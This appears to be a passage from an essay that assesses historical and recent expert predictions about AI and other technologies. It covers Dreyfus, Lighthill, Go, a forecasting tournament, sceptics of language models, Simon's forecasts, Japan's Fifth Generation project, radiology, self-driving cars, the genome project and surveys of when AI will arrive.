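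The 1992 claim has held so far. Today's good translation systems learned from examples, while Cyc, a hand-written database of common sense, never produced a competitive translator. Neural networks refute the 1965 claim about digital computers, because they run on such computers. Dreyfus assumed that a digital machine has to work with separate, definite facts. A network does arithmetic on billions of numbers, hardly any of which represents a fact on its own. This lets many weak considerations each shift its output slightly without the program going through a list of them.

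In 1972, Dreyfus asked whether a computer might learn as a child does. He said the question went beyond the techniques of the time, though he doubted that such an approach would work. In 1992, he welcomed neural networks as a more plausible approach because their designers supply examples instead of rules.

Dreyfus was a good judge of the programs he examined. A leading cyberneticist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

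### What he said about chess

According to a popular story, Dreyfus declared that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then lost to a computer himself. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces the story to a sentence in his 1965 report, which says that an early program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. Journalists turned this true statement about one game into a prediction.

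Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) reports that he described himself as a "rank amateur". His loss therefore showed that a program could play amateur chess by 1967, but not that his statement was wrong when he made it.

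The day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Dreyfus said on television that he had always accepted that computers could play world-champion chess in principle. Martin and Williams find support for this in the 1965 report. But they point to a table in which Dreyfus listed chess and Go as "uncomputable games". In their reconstruction of his argument, a computer could play chess well by calculating every line to the end, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by using rules of thumb to discard bad moves. There are at least 10^120 possible games, so it can't calculate them all. Nobody knew a shortcut, and Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could capture an expert's sense of which moves deserve attention.

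Nim, a game played with heaps of matches, has a shortcut that lets a computer play perfectly without looking ahead. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 matches, their sizes in binary are 011, 100 and 101. A player who always leaves an even number of ones in each column will win. Here only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the right move is to take two matches from the heap of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

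Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, without any such shortcut, and scored them with a formula its designers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Martin and Williams emphasise that it also stored 700,000 master games and favoured moves that had worked in them. They say Dreyfus overlooked this option, which uses experts' skill without anyone having to state it as rules. The criticism is fair, though the stored games helped mainly in the opening, and Deep Blue depended on search for the rest.

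Calling chess "uncomputable" was right in the strict sense that nobody can calculate the whole game, but wrong as a prediction of whether machines would beat people. Dreyfus may well have been right that grandmasters don't play by counting out moves, but it didn't follow that a machine had to play the same way. Unger and Moult made a similar mistake when they said programs would have to imitate the way proteins fold.

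### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's opinion of AI, so it asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers.

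The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided artificial intelligence research into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building general-purpose robots. Lighthill saw respectable progress in the first two but little in the bridge. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program handles more things.

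In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking n moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining about 35^n positions. That is 1.5 million for four moves and over two trillion for eight. A computer a thousand times faster can search less than two moves further in the same time, because two more moves multiply the number of positions by 35², or 1,225.

Lighthill was right that the number of chess positions grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead, but computing power was growing exponentially too, so this growth slows progress without stopping it. Programs can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best reduces the number of positions to search from 35^n to about 35^(n/2) for n moves ahead. Each extra move then takes about six times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, a program can look one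 move further about every five years.

James Lighthill's 1973 report on artificial intelligence said that the best chess programs played like experienced county club players in England and that masters beat them easily. Lighthill also thought chess could help to decide between his view and that of enthusiasts who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. Lighthill was therefore right about general intelligence, although chess was a poor test of it.

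Lighthill's clearest forecast was that it was "unrealistic" to expect, in the 20th century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. He presented this as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the work. The forecast had a date and a fairly clear standard, and it was right. He declined to speculate about anything after 2000.

His narrower judgements were less accurate. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and that programs could learn to recognise speech only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and people could buy dictation software. These systems learned from large numbers of examples, so nobody had to work through the combinations by hand.

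Lighthill's report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. He thought better of the line of work that eventually succeeded, saying that theorists who studied how networks of nerve cells might classify and generalise had "a real role to play in generating ideas".

### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics turned to Go, a board game with about 250 legal moves in a typical position. In 1997 the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who said it might be "a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

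Hut was a Go enthusiast, and he hedged his prediction with "may be". Many Go programmers reasoned the same way. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told the same newspaper that brute-force search was worthless in Go and that a program would have to play "smart like a person".

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, forecast that a machine using massive search would play Go at champion level within ten years. In 2014 *Go-bot, Go*, by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, described how programs were using randomness to get closer to mastering the game. Such a program plays a position out to the end thousands of times with partly random moves, and favors the moves that lead to the most wins. That year Rémi Coulom, whose program had just beaten a professional with a four-stone head start, guessed that a win without a head start was perhaps ten years away.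 AlphaGo beat a professional on even terms less than two years later.

Hsu's predicted date was the most accurate, but he expected the wrong method. AlphaGo also searched, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. One neural network, trained first on human games and then by playing against itself, picked out a few promising moves, and another estimated who was winning.

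This is close to the "global intuition and detailed counting out" that Dreyfus had said Go required. Fotland was also right, in that AlphaGo needed something like a person's sense of where to look. Neither man could tell from his insight into the game how long it would take to build a machine with that sense, or, in Dreyfus's case, that a digital computer could have it.

### A tournament with probabilities

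Dreyfus, Lighthill and Hut gave no probabilities, so we can't compute their Brier scores. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 169 people who took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics.

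In one forecasting exercise, superforecasters and domain experts estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%.

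Two well-known figures in AI safety had already disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, recorded his own probability as less than 8% and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose forecast about protein folding appeared earlier, as more than 16%.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
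|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | Below 8% | Above 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | Above 16% | Below 0.71 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky scored best of the four, but his forecast of about 16% still meant that a machine probably would not win gold. If no machine had won, the superforecasters would have had the best score, 0.0005.

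One event is too few to judge calibration by, but the tournament had three other questions about AI, on the best scores that models would reach on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for the results that occurred:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
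|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances they gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than her middle estimate about half the time. Both groups were far below that, and superforecasters gave the lower figure on every question. But the four results largely share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

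The same participants who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their better results on AI may be due as much to general optimism about their own subjects as to specialist knowledge.

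The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat simple rules that always predict no change or extend the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored these rules. Predicting no change would have failed completely on the Olympiad. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

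The institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the risk of human extinction. We therefore can't use the results to decide whose view of longer-term risks to trust.

Forecasters in other contests also underestimated AI progress, at least for a time. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, began running such contests in 2021. The median forecast was that the best model would score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and it scored 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public website Metaculus as the best calibrated, and a group of superforecasters as the furthest off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. It adds that machine-learning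 researchers surveyed in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, thought it would be years before an AI could write a high-school history essay.

The bias was smaller in forecasts of 2025 AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics and fairly close on using a computer and fixing software, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters seem to have considered how hard that test was instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores.

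### What language models would never do

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" could never learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because no text explains this. His reason, nearly the same as Bar-Hillel's, was that nobody writes down the most obvious facts. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering what happens to the object in his example.

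Other sceptics relied on tests. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems or added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning in their training data.

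Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave models the problems of that year's United States Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest and had experts grade the proofs. Most models scored below 5%. The researchers called current language models "inadequate" for rigorous mathematical reasoning. The claim was well supported for the models of March 2025, but it was out of date by July, when other systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

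François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed a series of tests called ARC to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In June 2024 he argued that language models work like a huge memory of patterns, and that making them larger does not make them more intelligent. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal.

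| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | None | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) report the early scores. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) report the later ones. People could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game when it appeared, so machines using the standard set-up still trail them, but most of the gap closed in eight months.

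Olympiad problems have known solutions, so solving them did not show that models could prove anything deep and new. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". Two years later, Claude had helped to settle the best-known open problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a certain smooth formula by much more than √x. Understanding AI (November 2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities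 (November 2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions.

Sceptics can reply that they meant models that only predict the next word. Newer systems also practise on problems with checkable answers, write out long chains of reasoning and use tools such as proof checkers. When OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's first test in December 2024, he treated it as a real advance because of differences like these, so his claim that size alone would not be enough may still be right. But most people who heard that "language models can't reason" wanted to know what the companies' next products would do. For them the claim was a poor guide, as the claim about "simple nuclear transfer" was for anyone wondering whether someone would clone a sheep.

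The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is that models are inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), a group at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text.

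Each question was one that some model had already got wrong, so the scores understate how reliable the models are in ordinary use. But the drop from about 97% to 86% shows that the models sometimes fail on questions they can answer, because repeating the questions would make no difference if a model always failed some and always passed the rest. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the same thing when they changed a name or a number. Their measurements have held up better than their conclusion that models cannot reason, since people who can reason make slips too.

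Small error rates matter most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, unless something catches its errors. Lean checked every line of Alpöge's proof, so it would have rejected an invalid step. Most work outside mathematics and programming has no such checker.

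## Experts who said a technology was near

According to Clarke's law, a distinguished scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. This has held up well in computing, where machines now do much of what the early enthusiasts said they would. But the enthusiasts were often wrong by decades about when a technology would arrive, which anyone planning around it also needs to know. The predictions to check are therefore those that included a date.

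### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve decisions in business and war. He had written it with Allen Newell, his partner in building one of the first AI programs. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints long passages of the talk. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. As evidence he cited one program that found proofs of theorems, another that played draughts fairly well, and several that played basic chess. He admitted that such examples were "still very few", and then made four predictions for the next ten years.

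| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one |
| A computer will write music that critics find has considerable aesthetic value | Too vague to score |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | It hasn't |

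The chess date refers to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which was not a title match. Crocker (1997) objected in *Re*, a mailing-list post from that autumn, that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and that it would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds. That objection no longer applied by 2006 at the latest, when a program on an ordinary computer beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

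For the theorem, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, from the same mailing list, cites the Robbins problem. This question about the algebra of logic had been open for about sixty years when a program settled it in 1996. But people had posed the question, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. The fast algorithm that Claude found in 2026, when its user had asked for something else, fits the whole description.

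The music prediction had arguably come true before Simon made it. He mentioned that a computer in Illinois was already composing music and that "a competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction was the boldest. Gigerenzer and Goldstein record that the talk drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Many researchers came to describe memory and reasoning in terms borrowed from computing, but most theories of personality or child development have never resembled programs.

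Some people doubted the predicted dates at the time. In a March 1958 reply quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), the mathematician Richard Bellman gave mock advice to anyone hoping to become a prophet "with honor". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the memories of a chess expert who read about the program behind the chess prediction and laughed because he knew too much about chess.

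Simon later conceded that he had been off by a factor of four on chess, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. Yet in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, he calls his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again. He had put "within ten years" in all four, and none was clearly right by then, so his assessment is defensible only if the point was to say what computers could do, regardless of the deadline.

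### Any work a man can do

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. The forecast failed badly, whether the twenty years ended in 1980 or, counting from the book, in 1985.

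Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's prediction about machines, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon based that expectation on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the tasks where machines' lead is smallest. The principle applies even if machines are better at everything, so the expectation doesn't soften his claim about what machines would be able to do.

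In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. This famous quote is probably not genuine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing a robot as ready to roam the Moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. In 1967 Minsky had predicted under his own name that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

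I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he had moved his forecast 24 years out, expecting a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious than these famous ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic, but the 42% who expected it to take more than 50 years were right.

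### Japan's Fifth Generation

A national programme can be easier to score than a lecture, because somebody has to write down what the money is for. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) proposed a new kind of computer for the 1990s that would reason with stored knowledge. (JIPDEC was a non-profit body that the Japanese government supported.) The plan included:

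- a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, costing at most 30% as much as human translators, who would handle the remaining 10%
- a typewriter that took dictation, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words
- a program that played Go at the first amateur grade
- a machine that made at least 100 million logical inferences a second, a thousand times more than the fastest of the day.

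Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project ran from 1982 to 1992. It cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). In June 1992 the New York Times described it as "fizzling to a close", in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project had missed many of its goals, and the government was offering the software free to anyone who wanted it.

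That same month the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel called the FGCS project "an outstanding success". Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, admits that he had sympathised with the project from the start, but he gives reasons for his verdict. The machines had reached 100 million inferences a second. The team had written both the operating system and the applications in a single logic-based language, and some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. He put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he expected more in the long run.

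Bibel declined to count how many of the 1981 report's targets were met, which he called the accountant's way of judging. Counting is the right way to judge a forecast, though it may be a poor way to judge research. He thought the public had mistaken a vision, included for political reasons, for the final goals. But the report lists the translator, the typewriter and the Go player under "Targets and specifications", with numbers, so the public had read it correctly.

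The project met its speed target, which engineers could approach by connecting more processors. The targets it missed needed ideas that nobody had yet. Dictation software was on sale by the late 1990s, and Go programs reached the amateur grade in the late 2000s, but both relied on statistics rather than the project's logic-based approach. The translation target was poor anyway, since it did not define "accuracy", and Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 that the last part of the work would be the hardest.

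### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

Both periods have now passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in the decade. In May 2026 there were 7,469 openings, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US labour bureau expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

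Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, and his prediction holds up much better on those terms. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* says he was right that radiologists now work with AI that matches or exceeds their performance. That is true of some tasks, but too generous for the whole job of reading scans. Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists’ services?* notes that the tools are concentrated on a few common conditions and do best in controlled tests. In a 2024 American College of Radiology survey, cited in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), only 46% of radiologists said AI's accuracy met their expectations.

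Radiologists can still be useful even when a machine beats the average radiologist. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford gives the example of an AI that finds 95% of the nodules in chest scans when radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of the nodules. The real gain is smaller, because faint nodules are hard for both to detect and because doctors don't always know when to overrule the machine. In one study, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

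Radiologists also do more than read scans. They advise other doctors, monitor patients, and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has helped make scans quicker and cheaper, so doctors order more of them, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Hinton's advice was worse than the forecast behind it. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school. A student who followed his advice in 2016 would have given up a place in a profession that was short of people by the time the training ended.

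### Driverless cars

Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix eight years later, in October 2020.

Brin's prediction was closer than the carmakers'. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing the self-driving system, and Argo closed. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars, each supervised by an employee on board.

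By then Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and it has expanded since. Driverless taxis are routine in some cities, but most people in the world still can't hail one.

A good demonstration of a self-driving car is little evidence of safety, the hardest part, because a car with almost any rate of fatal accidents could be filmed handling an afternoon's traffic. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. A fleet exactly that safe would have about a 5% chance of driving 240 million miles without a death, so a company would need roughly that many fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer.

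### The genome and the clinic

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", but gave no date. Francis Collins, who led the public project, made six dated predictions in a slide that year. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he reproduces them and says that all had come true "with some caveats". The verdicts below are a little stricter than his.

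| Prediction for 2010 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Genetic tests will predict the risk of a dozen conditions | Right |
| Doctors will be able to reduce the risk for several of them | Right |
| Many primary-care providers will begin to practise genetic medicine | Too vague to score |
| Genetic testing of embryos will be widely available, and people will fiercely debate its limits | Right, on a loose reading of "widely" |
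| The United States will ban genetic discrimination | Mostly right: a 2008 law covers health insurance and jobs, but not life insurance |
| Access to genetic medicine will remain unequal | Right, but hardly in doubt |

This is a good record, mostly because the predictions were cautious. The list did not include any improvement in people's health, so someone could have correctly believed all six predictions and still badly misjudged what the genome would do for patients by 2010. In the same article, Collins calls the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and says that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Fortune's *The great DNA letdown* (2010) complained from the investors' side that the products and profits people expected in 2000 had not appeared.

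Collins was less careful when he spoke to Congress in 2003. WORLD's *Humbled science* quotes him saying that by 2020 gene-based "designer drugs" were likely for conditions such as diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, and that the diagnosis and treatment of mental illness "will be transformed". By 2010 he was telling reporters that most of the revolution lay 10 to 20 years ahead, according to HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10*. In 2020 psychiatrists still diagnosed patients mainly by asking about their symptoms.

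He predicted the progress of sequencing machines much more accurately. The cost of sequencing DNA fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and in 2010 he expected a whole genome to cost under $1,000 within three to five years. The manufacturer Illumina announced that price in 2014 for customers who bought its largest system.

### Why the dates came too early

Money is the most obvious explanation for these predictions. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Muehlhauser quotes this from a magazine article of the time. Winston was criticizing his own field, which makes him more believable than a rival would be. Money could also explain the Fifth Generation report, which had to persuade a ministry, and the predictions of Musk, who was selling cars. It doesn't explain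 the prediction of Good, who had no intelligent machine to sell, or the 1972 survey, whose respondents didn't stand to gain grants from their answers.

Demonstrations misled even people who had nothing to sell. Most early AI programs, like the Georgetown-IBM translation program of 1954, worked on problems their makers had chosen. When Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, he found it growing explosively and thought general intelligence could not be far off. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods failed on larger problems. A person who plays good chess can usually hold a conversation and cross a road, so it was natural to think a chess program would soon do these things too.

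Some predicted dates turn out to be wrong because the work needs an idea that nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which takes only labour and money, from "insight". People predict grind fairly well, as Collins did with the price of sequencing and the Japanese engineers did with speed. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't about to be solved because it had been open for so long. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026, and the Lean community certified the proof. Someone who forecasts a technology by extrapolating computer speed is treating it as grind, and has to show that no insight is missing.

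The last source of delay is the time it takes for a working system to come into wide use. This was the main delay for both Hinton's forecast and the revolution Clinton predicted. Doctors, insurers and courts all have to change what they do, and faster technical progress doesn't make them change faster. The mammoth, by contrast, is late because its makers keep finding more genes to edit.

### Always twenty years away

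These cases are famous, and famous forecasts may be unusually bad. Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid this problem by studying 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, made between 1950 and 2012, and reducing each to a single date. Of the 62 predictions they classified as expert, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and both resembled the graph for 15 predictions that had already failed.

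They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions put its arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory had little support.

The comparison between experts and others was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reported that the published data had no column for expertise. The "expert authority" column marked predictions that came from an expert's unexplained intuition or from a non-expert relying on experts. Experts who gave reasons fell into the other group. At least five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and blamed a misunderstanding about what his coding meant. He added that others could find the error only because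 the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers are small. The people closest to the goal are the most optimistic, perhaps because they know more, or because people who think a goal is hopeless choose other work. The table doesn't show which. Every group except the last still favors 10 to 25 years.

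Even that cluster is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may reflect what a few social circles believed. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a cleaned-up version of the collection came from the field's founders, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the forecasts also can't be called failures yet, since a 2011 forecast of "16 to 25 years" refers to 2027 to 2036.

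Surveys avoid some of this by asking many researchers the same question at the same time. Katja Grace, who found the error in the 2012 paper, has led several since 2016. They ask people who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year in which the combined answers give this a 50% chance has moved as follows:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
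|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for AI moved 14 years earlier. It would have moved seven years later if AI were always the same distance away. Nearly all of the change happened in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Some of the nearer-term forecasts were also too late. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. Adding decades to every expert's date because Simon's was too early would have made these errors worse.

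The answers to the same surveys are a reason not to rely on any one of the dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so the two estimates should be about the same. But in 2023 the combined estimate for jobs was 2116, 69 years later than the one for tasks.

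## What lists of famous wrong predictions can and cannot show

A list of famous wrong predictions can't show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. Clarke compiled such a list in 1962, and magazines still publish them. A survey avoids this problem by recording every answer.

Suppose experts have called 1,000 technologies impossible. A writer could list ten embarrassing mistakes whether 50 of those claims had failed or 950, so the list cannot show how often experts are wrong.

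| | 950 of 1,000 claims hold | 50 of 1,000 claims hold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to choose from | 50 | 950 |
| Failures on a list of ten | 10 | 10 |
| Failures expected among ten claims drawn at random | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Ten claims drawn at random from the thousand would show whether 50 or 950 had held. If 50 had held, all ten would be wrong about 60% of the time. If 950 had held, the chance of that would be less than one in ten trillion.

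Correct impossibility claims are also easy to forget, because no later success draws attention to them. McGrath and Solter's sentence about cloning is famous because cloned lambs were born within two years.

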